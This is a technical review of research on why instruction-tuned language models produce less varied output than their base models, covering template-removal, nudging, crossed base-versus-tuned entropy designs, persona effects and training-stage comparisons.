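Nudging replaces the base model's choices exactly where that model is uncertain, and this alone could lower the branching factor. A distribution's entropy is at least the negative logarithm of its highest probability. With a threshold of 0.4 on that probability, every position that triggers a nudge therefore has an entropy of at least 0.92 nats, or 2.5 effective choices, before any top-p cut.

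Suppose that a base model has an entropy of 0.1 nats at 90 per cent of positions and 2 nats at the rest. Its average entropy is 0.29 nats, which gives a branching factor of 1.34. If a tuned model generates the words at the uncertain positions instead, with an entropy of 0.1 nats there too, the branching factor falls to 1.11. It falls even though the base model's predictions are unchanged at every position and the added words do not affect what follows.

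How far this applies to the real experiment depends on which model's probabilities were used at the nudged positions. Yang and Holtzman say only that they computed the branching factor as before, and they do not give the threshold. If they used the base model's probabilities throughout, nudging could lower the branching factor only by changing later predictions. Even then, the nudged words need not be typical of an assistant to have this effect. Any sensible word can make the rest of a sentence more predictable, whereas a base model sampling at temperature 1 will sometimes pick an odd word and become less certain afterwards.

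A control could separate these explanations by supplying the same number of words from another source at similarly uncertain positions. The small base model, Llama-3-8B, would be a good source because its words would be fluent but not the product of tuning. If the branching factor fell by a similar amount, assistant-like wording would not be necessary for the fall. If it fell much less, the difference would indicate how much the tuned model's wording contributed. Neither Fei and colleagues nor Yang and Holtzman report this control, so these outcomes are hypothetical.

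The timing of the nudges gives some support to the steering account. If most nudges come early, the base model chooses most of the later tokens itself, so the replaced tokens can directly explain little of any gap that remains late in the answer. A cleaner test would stop the nudging after 20 tokens and measure only the later text, which the base model would generate alone.

### Examples in the prompt

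Examples in the prompt can steer a base model without replacing any of its choices. Lin and colleagues began each prompt with 1,011 tokens of text, which contained general instructions on how an assistant should behave and three questions with carefully styled answers. The new question followed. Language models from OpenAI then rated the base model's answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

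| Base model | Prompted base model | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B scored 2.90 with only a simple template, so the prompt closed most of the gap. Lin and colleagues caution that maths, coding and interactive tasks may still need tuning.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) also get base models to produce answers in the style of tuned models by putting examples in the prompt. Their materials include an instruction to summarise an answer in two or three sentences, with everything someone would need to write a similar one. Such a summary would give a base model information about content as well as style, making it a much stronger hint than "Sure".

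Lake and colleagues argue instead that tuned models' answers vary less because tuning gathers information into longer, more standardised answers, while preserving the base model's useful behaviour. They distinguish two forms of pluralism. In distributional pluralism, separate answers take different positions, while in Overton pluralism one answer covers a range of reasonable positions. They classify each answer as positive, negative, both or neither. If a base model says yes half the time and no half the time, and a tuned model always sets out both sides, the tuned answers are more alike but still include both positions. Text-davinci-002's tendency to reply that there was no single answer could be a crude form of Overton pluralism.

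These results show that base models can write like tuned ones, but not that their probability becomes as concentrated when they do. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, so they got one answer per question whether that token had a probability of 0.4 or 0.97. Two models could also write answers similar in style and content even if one spread its probability over many more wordings. Llama-3-70B and its tuned version had nearly equal branching factors on exam questions with worked examples, but that test used a low temperature, so the result only hints that a prompt can close the gap.

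### Replacing the model's own text with random tokens

The branching factor usually falls as the model generates an answer, even without nudges and when the prompt is a string of random tokens. Stylistic openings can hardly explain the fall there, because a random string contains no task. In the revised version of their paper, Yang and Holtzman therefore test whether the fall depends on tuning.

In the ordinary condition, a model generates an answer while conditioning on its own text. In the other condition, the researchers replace the first 30 or 60 tokens of the answer with the same number of tokens drawn at random, and the model continues from there. Both runs use the same weights, and the researchers compare the branching factor at the same positions in the answer. They do this for three pairs of base and tuned models.

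The random tokens sharply raised the branching factor in both base and tuned models, and it generally fell again as the models generated their own text. The tuned models' branching factor stayed much lower throughout and fell faster after the interruption. The result was less clear for Qwen3-4B-Instruct because its branching factor started at only about 1.1 to 1.4 and sampling noise could affect the shape of its curve.

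Base models' predictions narrow as they generate text, widen when random tokens replace that text, and then narrow again, so instruction tuning is not necessary for the branching factor to fall over the course of an answer. But tuning does appear to set how low the branching factor is and how quickly it falls, because tuned models stay below their base versions even after a block of text that neither model wrote. The whole gap is therefore unlikely to come from tuned models writing more predictable text for themselves. The chat template could still contribute, since it may differ between the two models even when the random tokens are the same.

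Why the random tokens have this effect is less clear. Yang and colleagues say that only the source of the prefix changes, but the new prefix is also nonsense. A model might become uncertain because it did not write the text, or because the text gives it no sensible way to continue. Replacing the answer with fluent text written by a person or another model would help distinguish these explanations. The falling branching factor does not show that the models recover a sensible answer, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

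### Unexpected feedback

A related experiment in the revised paper uses meaningful text as well as noise. Each prompt describes a task, the current situation and a plan, followed by a message reporting what has just happened. The model must revise the plan if necessary and choose the next action. The four kinds of task involve a chess endgame, a warehouse robot, a faulty Python program and a search-and-rescue drone.

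Only the message changes between conditions. In the control, the robot reaches a corridor with its package secure, as planned. In the adversarial condition, something disrupts the plan, such as a cart blocking the corridor. In the noise condition, the message is a string of random characters. Both adversarial messages and noise increased the branching factor relative to the control. The effect was largest in the less heavily tuned models and sometimes almost zero in the most heavily tuned ones.

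The researchers conclude that unexpected text makes a model's next predictions less concentrated, whether or not the text is meaningful. They give the same explanation for an earlier result, in which longer lists of banned words sometimes increased the branching factor. But a blocked corridor also changes the task. The robot would usually take the next step of its plan, but once the plan fails, it may have several reasonable alternatives. A suitable control would be an equally surprising message that still left only one sensible action, such as a report of an unusual event that forced the robot to stop.

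## Removing the chat format from a tuned model

A tuned model normally receives each request inside a chat template. A researcher can send the same request without the template's role markers and special tokens, keeping the weights unchanged so that any change in the answers comes from the framing of the prompt. If the answers become more varied, the template helps trigger the narrow predictions.

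### Nine tasks with and without the template

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five small tuned models with each model's full chat template and with only the instruction. Six of the nine tasks called for a written answer, such as a sentence containing the words "hay", "eat" and "horse" (CommonGen) or the rest of a short story (ROCStories). For these tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts and computed the mean embedding distance. In the other three tasks, each model produced 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations. GPT-4o reduced each output to one label, such as a topic or title, and the score was the entropy of the labels.

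| Tuned model | CommonGen, template | CommonGen, bare | ROCStories, template | ROCStories, bare | Books, template | Books, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
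| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

The bare instruction gave more variety than the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The template gave more variety for Llama on CommonGen, Tulu on travel, and Qwen on news and books, by about 10 per cent or less in each case. The template made a large difference to short stories but a small one to CommonGen, where the required words settle much of the content.

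The paper defines its label scores as entropy divided by the maximum possible entropy, which cannot exceed 1, but many of the published values are far higher. They are probably unnormalized entropies. If so, they can still be used to compare the two prompts on the same task.

Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which was tuned only with supervised fine-tuning, wrote stories with the chat template that were as varied as those Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote without it. The two models have closely related bases, so differences in tuning can matter as much as whether a template is used.

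Yun and colleagues also tried two ways of restoring variety while keeping the template. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than with the bare instruction. Asking a small Llama model to be creative raised the entropy of its news topics from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 without the template. But it raised the distance between the model's short stories only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction, and it made the model's book recommendations less varied.

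### Special tokens, role names and layout

To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues gave three of the models four versions of the same prompt:

- the full template, with the special tokens from tuning;
- a fake template, with the same layout but invented strings in place of the special tokens;
- a minimal dialogue, with "user:" before the instruction and "assistant:" after it;
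- the instruction alone.

Replacing the special tokens with invented ones changed little. The minimal dialogue gave more variety than either template, but still much less than the instruction alone. The models therefore seem to respond to anything that looks like a conversation with an assistant, even without the exact tokens used in tuning.

The four versions do not isolate the layout perfectly. Llama's fake template still contained the words "user" and "assistant", so it still named the roles. Qwen's full and fake templates both told the model it was a helpful assistant, a sentence missing from the two simpler versions. The comparison also used only tuned models. Role names might also narrow the predictions of base models, which have seen many transcripts in pretraining.

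Yun and colleagues then measured next-token entropy over the first 50 output tokens for 128 instructions. Entropy was consistently lower with the chat template, which they describe as restricting the model early to a narrow range of continuations. Only the prompt format can explain the difference at the first token. At later tokens, the text the model has already generated also differs between the conditions and could contribute to the difference in entropy.

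However, part of the extra entropy at the start may come from uncertainty about what kind of text to produce, which a base model also has when given only a question. The tuned model could still have only one likely answer once it starts to answer.

### Answers and continued documents

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) shows what tuned models write when nothing in the prompt marks an assistant's turn. Kwon and Zou gave sixteen models short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's think step by step." With a chat template, the models often replied by asking what the user wanted to think about. Without one, a Llama model wrote part of a novel, a DeepSeek model wrote about Bible verses, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Some Llama outputs repeated a website's invitation to follow it on Facebook. About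 6.8 per cent of all outputs became repetitive, usually until they reached the length limit.

These outputs resemble pages from a training set more than answers to a user, but some still contain an assistant's phrasing. Of the Qwen outputs that became repetitive, 27.8 per cent contained polite phrases such as "feel free to" or "let me know". Removing the template also does not spread a model's outputs evenly across subjects. More than half of those from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models concerned programming or mathematics.

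In a smaller experiment, Kwon and Zou removed the template from fourteen models and asked each for 50 metaphors about time, the example that *Artificial Hivemind* had made well known. They report that metaphors written with the template mostly compared time to a river or a weaver, while those written without it also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Their evidence is a plot of the outputs' first two principal components, in which the outputs are more spread out without the template. They give no diversity score, and the plot pools all the models, so the wider spread could mean that each model became more varied or that the models became less like one another while each stayed narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues could not confirm two clusters in the original responses, which is another reason for caution about the comparison.

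If a model sometimes fails to answer, a diversity score can rise even though the answers are as alike as before. Suppose ten answers to a prompt have a mean pairwise embedding distance of 0.20. If one is replaced by unrelated text at a distance of 0.80 from the rest, nine of the 45 pairs have a distance of 0.80, and the mean rises to 0.32. If two are replaced by unrelated texts that are also 0.80 from each other, the mean rises to 0.43. One or two failures in every ten outputs could therefore produce a change as large as Llama's on ROCStories, from 0.19 to 0.38.

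### Training and testing in different formats

Yun and colleagues' fine-tuning runs give some idea of how serious this problem is. They trained the base model Llama-3.2-3B on the instruction data from Tulu 3, once with a chat template and once with bare instructions. They tested the first version with and without the template, and the second only without it. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, such as those about format.

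| Training and test format | ROCStories diversity | WritingPrompts diversity | Natural Questions diversity | GSM8K accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tuning | not reported | not reported | not reported | 26.2% | 18.0% |
| Template, tested with template | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
| Template, tested bare | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Bare, tested bare | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 43.6% | 31.4% |

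Without its template, the template-trained model did slightly worse than the base model on both benchmarks. It lost most of its gains from tuning on these tasks, so its extra variety probably includes some failures to answer as an assistant. However, removing the template made no difference on the MMLU exam questions, and it raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 16.5 to 30.5 per cent.

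The version trained on bare instructions is a better test, because it had learned to respond to them and kept the gains on both benchmarks. Its outputs were more varied than the template condition's on eight of the nine tasks. On ROCStories, the increase was only about a third as large as when the template was removed from the other version. On WritingPrompts, where the model writes a story from a premise, it was about four fifths as large, and on Natural Questions it was larger still. Much of the increase for short stories may therefore come from the mismatch between training and test formats, but a mismatch cannot explain the results for longer stories and questions.

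Yun and colleagues tried two ways to weaken the template's effect, with limited success. When they varied the chat format, diversity on ROCStories was 0.37, almost the same as with a single template. When they made a third of the training data ordinary text with no chat format, diversity was 0.38. Each figure comes from one training run, so such small differences may be noise.

To check quality further, they sampled 32 answers to each of 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, and used a reward model to choose the best. The template-trained model won more often with its template than without it, however many answers the reward model could choose from. Answers produced without the template were more varied, which should have improved the best one, so the bare prompt must have lowered their quality. The version trained on bare instructions did better than the template-trained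 one. The researchers ran these checks only on their own 3-billion-parameter model, not on the five released models used for the main result.

### Stories with a supplied opening

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, dealt with the same problem by giving the models a piece of story to continue. They took 53 premises from a writing forum, each with 50 stories by people, and put the first 20 tokens of one of those stories at the end of each prompt. Base models in particular had tended to produce repetition or something other than a story without these openings. Each of five model families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then wrote 50 stories per premise under three conditions:

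1. The base model completed a plain text that gave the premise and the opening.
2. The tuned model completed exactly the same text.
3. The tuned model received the premise and opening in its chat template, with an instruction to write a story.

Diversity fell from base to tuned model in every family and on every measure, and the chat template typically reduced it further. The base model and the tuned model without the template differ only in their weights, so at least part of the loss does not depend on the template. Adding the template also meant replacing the words "The story is as follows" with an instruction, so the further loss could come partly from the wording.

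Every story began from a different human opening, so the prompts supplied some variety in all three conditions. The researchers also measured precision, the share of generated stories that fall close to human ones in embedding space, which was higher for the tuned models. The base models' greater variety may therefore include some poorer stories, even though the openings kept the models on task.

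### Removing the reasoning but keeping the assistant's turn

Removing only the reasoning that comes before an answer gives a different result. The reasoning itself could plausibly narrow the output, because once a long trace reaches a conclusion, little about the answer is left to determine. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the Olmo 3 Think models, which usually reason at length before answering. They prefilled an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn, so that the model went straight to its answer. In the ordinary condition, they deleted the reasoning before measuring diversity, so that they could compare final answers in both cases.

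For the final Think model, accuracy fell by 8 points on IFEval, 18 on GSM8K, 20 and 32 on two programming tests, 28 on algebra problems and about 31 on geometry problems. It rose from 15.8 to 27.7 per cent on CRUXEval, a third programming test, in which the model predicts a program's output.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity did not recover on any task. Mean embedding distance rose only slightly, from 0.196 to 0.221 on IFEval and from 0.199 to 0.245 on WritingPrompts. The base model scored 0.349 and 0.540, so most of the gap remained. The stories generated without reasoning still beat the base model's in 93 per cent of comparisons by a language-model judge, which suggests that the model was still doing the task.

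Their detailed results for summaries do not fit this conclusion.

| Summarization task | Base diversity | Think diversity | Think diversity, no reasoning | Think win rate | Think win rate, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (forum posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

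Diversity roughly doubled on two of the tasks and nearly returned to the base level on TL;DR. The win rates, which come from a judge comparing each summary with a reference, also fell sharply. Bad summaries can differ in many ways, so this may be another case in which failures raise the diversity score. On the other twelve tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model. This is good evidence that suppressing the reasoning does not restore variety on those tasks.

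Embedding distance may have missed an increase in contradictions between answers. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to score pairs of answers from supporting to contradicting each other, with higher scores for more contradiction. On GSM8K without reasoning, this score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, though the embedding distance hardly moved. Two worked solutions can have similar embeddings and still end in different numbers, and the lower accuracy suggests that much of the extra variety consisted of wrong answers.

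Karouzos and colleagues infer that the narrowing lies in the learned weights and not in the generation format. Their experiment supports this for the reasoning format but does not test the chat template, because a prompt with an empty reasoning block still contains the role markers, and the model still writes in the assistant's turn. Yun and colleagues removed those markers, which cue the model to write as an assistant. The two results are compatible if tuning has taught a model to give a narrow range of answers in the assistant's turn, whether or not it reasons first. That learned behavior would persist without the reasoning but be less likely to appear without the template.

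The studies also used different models, and Yun and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature than Karouzos and colleagues. Testing Olmo 3 Think without the template, without the reasoning, and without either would make the two effects comparable. The prompts would need to keep the model on the task without its template, as in Peeperkorn and colleagues' experiment.

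## Giving base and tuned models the same text to read

In a crossed design, researchers run the base and tuned models over the same finished texts and record the next-token entropy at each position. Because neither model generates any text during the test, researchers can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text by changing one and holding the other fixed.

### Splitting the gap between text and weights

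Let H(B, b) be the average entropy of the base weights on base text, and H(T, t) that of the tuned weights on tuned text. The usual comparison measures the gap

G = H(B, b) − H(T, t)

A crossed design adds H(B, t), the base model's entropy on tuned text, and H(T, b), the tuned model's entropy on base text. Changing the text first and the weights second gives

G = [H(B, b) − H(B, t)] + [H(B, t) − H(T, t)]

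where the text effect comes first and the weights effect second. Changing the weights first gives

G = [H(B, b) − H(T, b)] + [H(T, b) − H(T, t)]

where the weights effect comes first. Both sums are exact, but they can credit the text with different amounts. The difference is the interaction,

I = [H(T, b) − H(T, t)] − [H(B, b) − H(B, t)]

which is zero if both models respond equally to the change of text. When I is positive, the text gets more of the credit if the weights change first, and the weights get correspondingly less. Averaging the two orders, a rule that game theorists call the Shapley value, gives a single share for each cause. But the average hides I, which is informative in itself because it measures how far tuning changed the model's response to text.

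If the steering account behind the nudging experiments is right, H(B, t) should be far below H(B, b) and close to H(T, t).

### Abstracts by people and by ChatGPT

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, gave base and tuned models the same texts, though their aim was to find out why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They sampled 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one, and then had it write a new abstract of about 200 words from the summary. They ran both the original and the ChatGPT abstracts through the base and chat versions of three Llama models.

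| Model | Human text, base | Human text, chat | AI text, base | AI text, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 | 1.051 | 1.633 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 | 1.174 | 1.928 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 | 1.731 | 1.838 | 1.653 |

For Llama 3 8B, the value falls by 0.697 from the base model on human text to the chat model on AI text, and the change of text explains almost none of this fall. If the text changes first, the value rises by 0.066, then falls by 0.763 when the weights change. If the weights change first, the value falls by 0.688, then by another 0.009 when the text changes.

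The order matters more for Llama 2. Of a total fall of 0.730, the text either raises the value by 0.017 or lowers it by 0.165, because only the chat model responds noticeably to the AI abstracts. Llama 3.1 has a total fall of 0.201, of which the weights account for 0.185 or 0.123, depending on the order. Its base model gives almost the same value as Llama 3's on these texts, so the difference comes from the chat models. Meta had presumably changed its tuning between the two releases, but Juzek and Ward do not investigate this. Two tuned models of the same size from one developer can differ severalfold in how much their weights narrow the predictions.

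It is not entirely clear what the numbers measure. Juzek and Ward call them per-word entropy and interpret them as surprise, but their printed formula averages −p log p over the words that actually occurred. No such term can exceed 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, so the average could not reach even the lowest value in the table. The numbers are probably either the entropy over the whole vocabulary or the average surprise. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that instruction tuning lowered models' entropy on their own output but raised their average surprise on human text. In the table, tuning lowers the value for human text in all three pairs, which fits entropy better than surprise. The unit could still be nats or bits.

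The choice of texts also limits what the table can show about the usual gap between base and tuned models. People wrote one set and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the other, so none of the text was generated by the Llama models. The experiment therefore measures the effect of another chatbot's style, with the subject matter held roughly constant, and not the effect of a tuned model's own answers. The abstracts also did not follow a question or an opening such as "Sure".

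### A model's own answers

G. and Lindsey did use models' own answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat answered the same 20 questions, such as "What is dark matter?" and "How do I make a good cup of coffee?" The tuned Llama model and its base version then processed each set of answers as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and without a chat template.

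In every format, the tuned model's entropy was much lower on its own answers than on other answers. Placing text in the assistant's turn lowered its entropy further, and the gap between its own answers and the others was largest there. The base model's entropy was nearly the same on Llama's answers as on the other models' answers, and the format made only a modest difference.

The effects of authorship and format therefore depend on the weights. Switching from another model's answer to Llama's own lowers the entropy with the tuned weights but changes almost nothing with the base weights. If we start from the base weights, nearly all of the self-text effect counts as an effect of the weights, but if we start from the tuned weights, it counts as an effect of the text. Both descriptions are correct, because tuning changed the weights in a way that appears most strongly on particular text.

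G. and Lindsey also had all five tuned models process all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply easier for any model to predict, every model should have had its lowest entropy on those. The flat result for the base model is also evidence against that explanation. If each model's lowest value had fallen on one of the five sets at random, this pattern would occur about once in 3,125 times, so it is unlikely to be an accident. However, all the answers were to the same 20 fairly simple questions.

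*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) gives a similar result for long reasoning. When Qwen3-30B-A3B processed about 2,000 reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B, it had higher entropy than QwQ-32B on every type of token. The two models mostly agreed on which positions were uncertain, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.84. But the paper did not run QwQ-32B on traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B might have had higher entropy on any text.

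### How large the self-text effect is

G. and Lindsey's most striking figures come from a much looser comparison. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 1.74 nats (5.7 effective choices) on web text without a chat template and 0.02 nats (1.02 effective choices) on its own chat output. But the web text differed in authorship, format and subject, and much of it was probably less predictable than an explanation of how vaccines work. The comparison shows that the same weights can produce broad or narrow distributions depending on the input, but not which feature of the input is responsible.

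The paper's abstract instead reports that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy "across model families and size classes". This ratio cannot hold in every size class for answers to the same questions, because that comparison found essentially no advantage for a model's own text in the smallest models. The ratio presumably also includes differences in role or type of text.

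They also measured entropy in simulated conversations on 30 topics. It was significantly lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's turns for all five tuned models tested. But a small Qwen model had written the user's turns, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of who wrote the text. Only the test that placed the same answers in each turn separates the two.

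With the questions held constant, the self-text effect was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters, or about 10 to 33 per cent fewer effective choices. Yang and colleagues found a two-to-fivefold gap between base and tuned models, which corresponds to 0.69 to 1.61 nats. The studies used different tasks and sampling methods, so the comparison is rough, but the self-text effect looks too small to explain the whole gap. It could still explain a substantial part for some models.

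### Model size

G. and Lindsey compared two or three tuned models in each of four size classes, at about 2, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters. Near 2 billion, a model's entropy on its own answers was about the same as on the five larger models' answers, or slightly higher. In the larger classes, a model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on other models' answers, and the gap grew with each size class.

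The classes contain different mixtures of model families, so differences in tuning could contribute to the trend. Small models' answers may also be harder to predict than those of the larger models in the comparison set, which would hide a self-text effect. Still, Yang and colleagues found large gaps between base and tuned models at 8 billion parameters, where the self-text effect is weaker than at 70 billion, so tuned models seem able to concentrate probability without responding strongly to their own writing.

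### Personas

The assistant's usual voice contributes to the effect, but the effect also occurs without it. G. and Lindsey gave all five models a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told them to be a pirate or a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers, even though every answer came from the same type of character.

A further experiment had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generate answers under one of eight personas and process them under the same persona or a different one. Entropy was lowest when both personas were the default assistant, slightly higher when both were the same other persona, and higher still when they differed. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

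*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) shows how this difference changes over the course of an answer. The tuned Llama model took the roles of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and wrote about looking at the stars in each role. It then processed each answer twice, once under the original role prompt and once under a prompt telling it to be a helpful assistant. The average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt. The difference had narrowed by about token 80, as the earlier words made the character clear.

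The same weights produced and processed this text, so a text is on-policy only if the prompt matches as well as the weights. This is a problem for crossed designs, because a model may be unlikely to write its own answer once the question or system prompt is removed.

Low entropy also does not show that a model treats a text as its own. G. asked the tuned Llama model whether it had written various short passages. It had very low entropy on famous texts, such as lines from Shakespeare, but gave almost no probability to having written them. For summaries written under 22 personas, the answer depended more on the assistant's entropy on the text minus the persona's own entropy on it. The larger this difference, the less often the assistant answered that it had written the summary, with a correlation of −0.81. "Self-recognition", G. and Lindsey's name for the entropy effect, is therefore an interpretation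 of a measured difference in entropy between texts.

### Training stages

G. and Lindsey also measured successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B. Each checkpoint processed its own answers and the fixed set of answers from the five other models. The table gives each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers relative to its entropy on the other models' answers.

| Checkpoint | Assistant's turn | User's turn or no template |
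|---|---|---|
| Base | about the same | about the same |
| After SFT | lower | higher |
| After DPO | lower | lower |
| After RLVR | lower, by a wider margin | lower, with the largest widening |

The effect first appears after SFT, and only in the assistant's turn. DPO extends it to the other two formats, and RLVR strengthens it in all three. Since SFT and DPO normally train on text the model didn't write, G. and Lindsey conclude that a model doesn't need to train on its own output to develop lower entropy on it. They suggest that how developers select the data, or the practice of training only on the assistant's turns, may matter more.

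However, each checkpoint processes its own answers, so a wider gap after DPO could mean that the weights respond more strongly to on-policy text, or that DPO made the answers more formulaic and easier for any model to predict. The higher entropy on the SFT model's own answers outside the assistant's turn suggests that the texts differed in difficulty. Running every checkpoint on every other checkpoint's answers would separate these possibilities. The results also come from one sequence of training runs in which the data changed along with the method.

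### Base models on tuned models' text

The steering account predicts that the base model will have low entropy on tuned text, so the absolute entropy is the most important result for that account. G. and Lindsey discuss only how little the entropy varied between the five sources, and it could have been similarly low or similarly high on all of them.

The abstracts provide entropy values for the base models on ChatGPT's text: 1.633 for Llama 2 7B, 1.928 for Llama 3 8B and 1.838 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the unit is nats, these correspond to between five and seven effective choices per token. ChatGPT's style alone did not make the base models' predictions narrow, and for two of the three it slightly raised entropy compared with human text.

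Biomedical abstracts may be an unfavourable case. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, used a small base model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, to tell machine text from human text. Choosing the text with lower entropy picked out the machine text in a random pair about 81 per cent of the time, averaged over seven datasets and five tuned models. This rose to 93 per cent for answers to general questions and fell to 70 per cent for biomedical ones. This base model therefore usually had lower entropy on tuned models' text, but these percentages measure the consistency of the difference, not its size.

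The result also depends on which model reads the text. On text from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the rule was right 84 per cent of the time with the Qwen model but only 41 per cent with Falcon-7B, an older model, so Falcon more often had higher entropy on the machine text. This may be because newer models saw more chatbot output in pretraining, but Wang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct also continued the same human openings with and without an instruction. The detector never received the instruction, so only the text it read changed. For general questions and encyclopedia passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the base model's entropy was lower on the text written with an instruction. For CNN/DailyMail news and another set of Wikipedia passages, the instruction mainly made the predictions of the base model and its tuned version more similar. Both changes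 occurred on XSum news. These results support a weaker form of the steering account, in which instructions lead a tuned model to write text that is somewhat more predictable to a base model as well.

The other part of the text effect is the base model's entropy on its own output. Cao and colleagues had base models of up to 70 billion parameters continue human texts from the first 128 tokens. The models' entropy was well above their average surprisal on the real continuation, and for stories and Wikipedia articles it kept rising as the output got longer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors, since an odd word makes the following words harder to predict. Yang and colleagues, who removed unlikely tokens with a top-p cutoff, found instead that the branching factor usually fell over the course of an answer.

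When a base model samples without a cutoff, part of its gap from the tuned model may arise because its own text deteriorates. A crossed design would count this as a text effect even if tuned text were no easier for the base model to predict than competent human writing. Using human text as the baseline would avoid this.

The closest thing to a direct test is G. and Lindsey's comparison of the OLMo-3 base checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on tuned models' answers to the same questions. The two entropies were about the same, so H(B, b) − H(B, t) was near zero, whereas the steering account predicts much lower entropy on the tuned answers. But the tuned answers came from other model families, and a base model given a question in a chat format may already write something close to an assistant's answer. Running the OLMo-3 base model over answers from its own tuned version,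 with and without the question, would show whether either factor hid an effect of the text.

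## Signals inside the model that lower its uncertainty

Tuned models have lower entropy on their own answers than on other models' answers to the same questions. G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to how unpredictable the recent text was for the model. They found activations that reflect how unlikely the latest token was under the previous prediction. The next prediction tends to be narrower after an unsurprising token than after a surprising one. A tuned model's own answers consist mostly of tokens it gave a high probability, so reading them could keep its entropy low.

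Base models also become less uncertain after predictable text. When the base Llama-3.1-70B continued web text at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed roughly level as the text got longer. At lower temperatures, which favour unsurprising tokens, its entropy fell. But low-temperature text tends to become repetitive, which could also explain the fall.

### Appending a single token

For a more controlled test, G. and Lindsey fixed a context and recorded the entropy, H, of the model's next-token distribution. They appended one token from that distribution, recorded its surprise, S, and measured the entropy, H′, at the next position. They then repeated this with tokens of other ranks, twenty in all. In one chat context, for example, the most probable token was "were", and less likely choices included "lived" and "built". The results roughly followed a straight line:

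(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + b

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is zero when the token is as surprising as an average draw from the distribution. The slope, a, measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and the intercept, b, is the relative change in entropy when excess surprise is zero.

Suppose that H is 0.5 nats and a is 0.2. These values are invented, as are the two values of b in the table.

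| Surprise of the appended token | New entropy if b = 0 | New entropy if b = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.42 nats | 0.27 nats |
| 0.5 nats | 0.50 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 1.5 nats | 0.70 nats | 0.55 nats |

G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three settings: the tuned Llama model on 20 questions in its chat template, the tuned model on 50 passages of web text without the template, and the base model on the same passages. The slope was similar in all three. The intercept, b, was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat setting.

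At a temperature of 1, excess surprise averages zero, so the expected relative change is b. Entropy should stay level on average if b is zero, as it did in the base model's continuations, but it falls if b is negative, even when every token is as surprising as expected. Sensitivity to surprise therefore cannot explain the whole fall in entropy in the chat setting.

It is unclear what else makes b negative in the chat setting, because that setting differed from the others in several ways. The researchers measured b at the end of the prompt, where the next token begins an answer and may settle what kind of answer follows. They also did not give the base model the same questions in a chat template. The negative value could therefore reflect the position, the questions, the template or the tuned weights. It probably changes during an answer, since a 30 per cent fall in entropy at every token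 would leave only 3 per cent after ten tokens.

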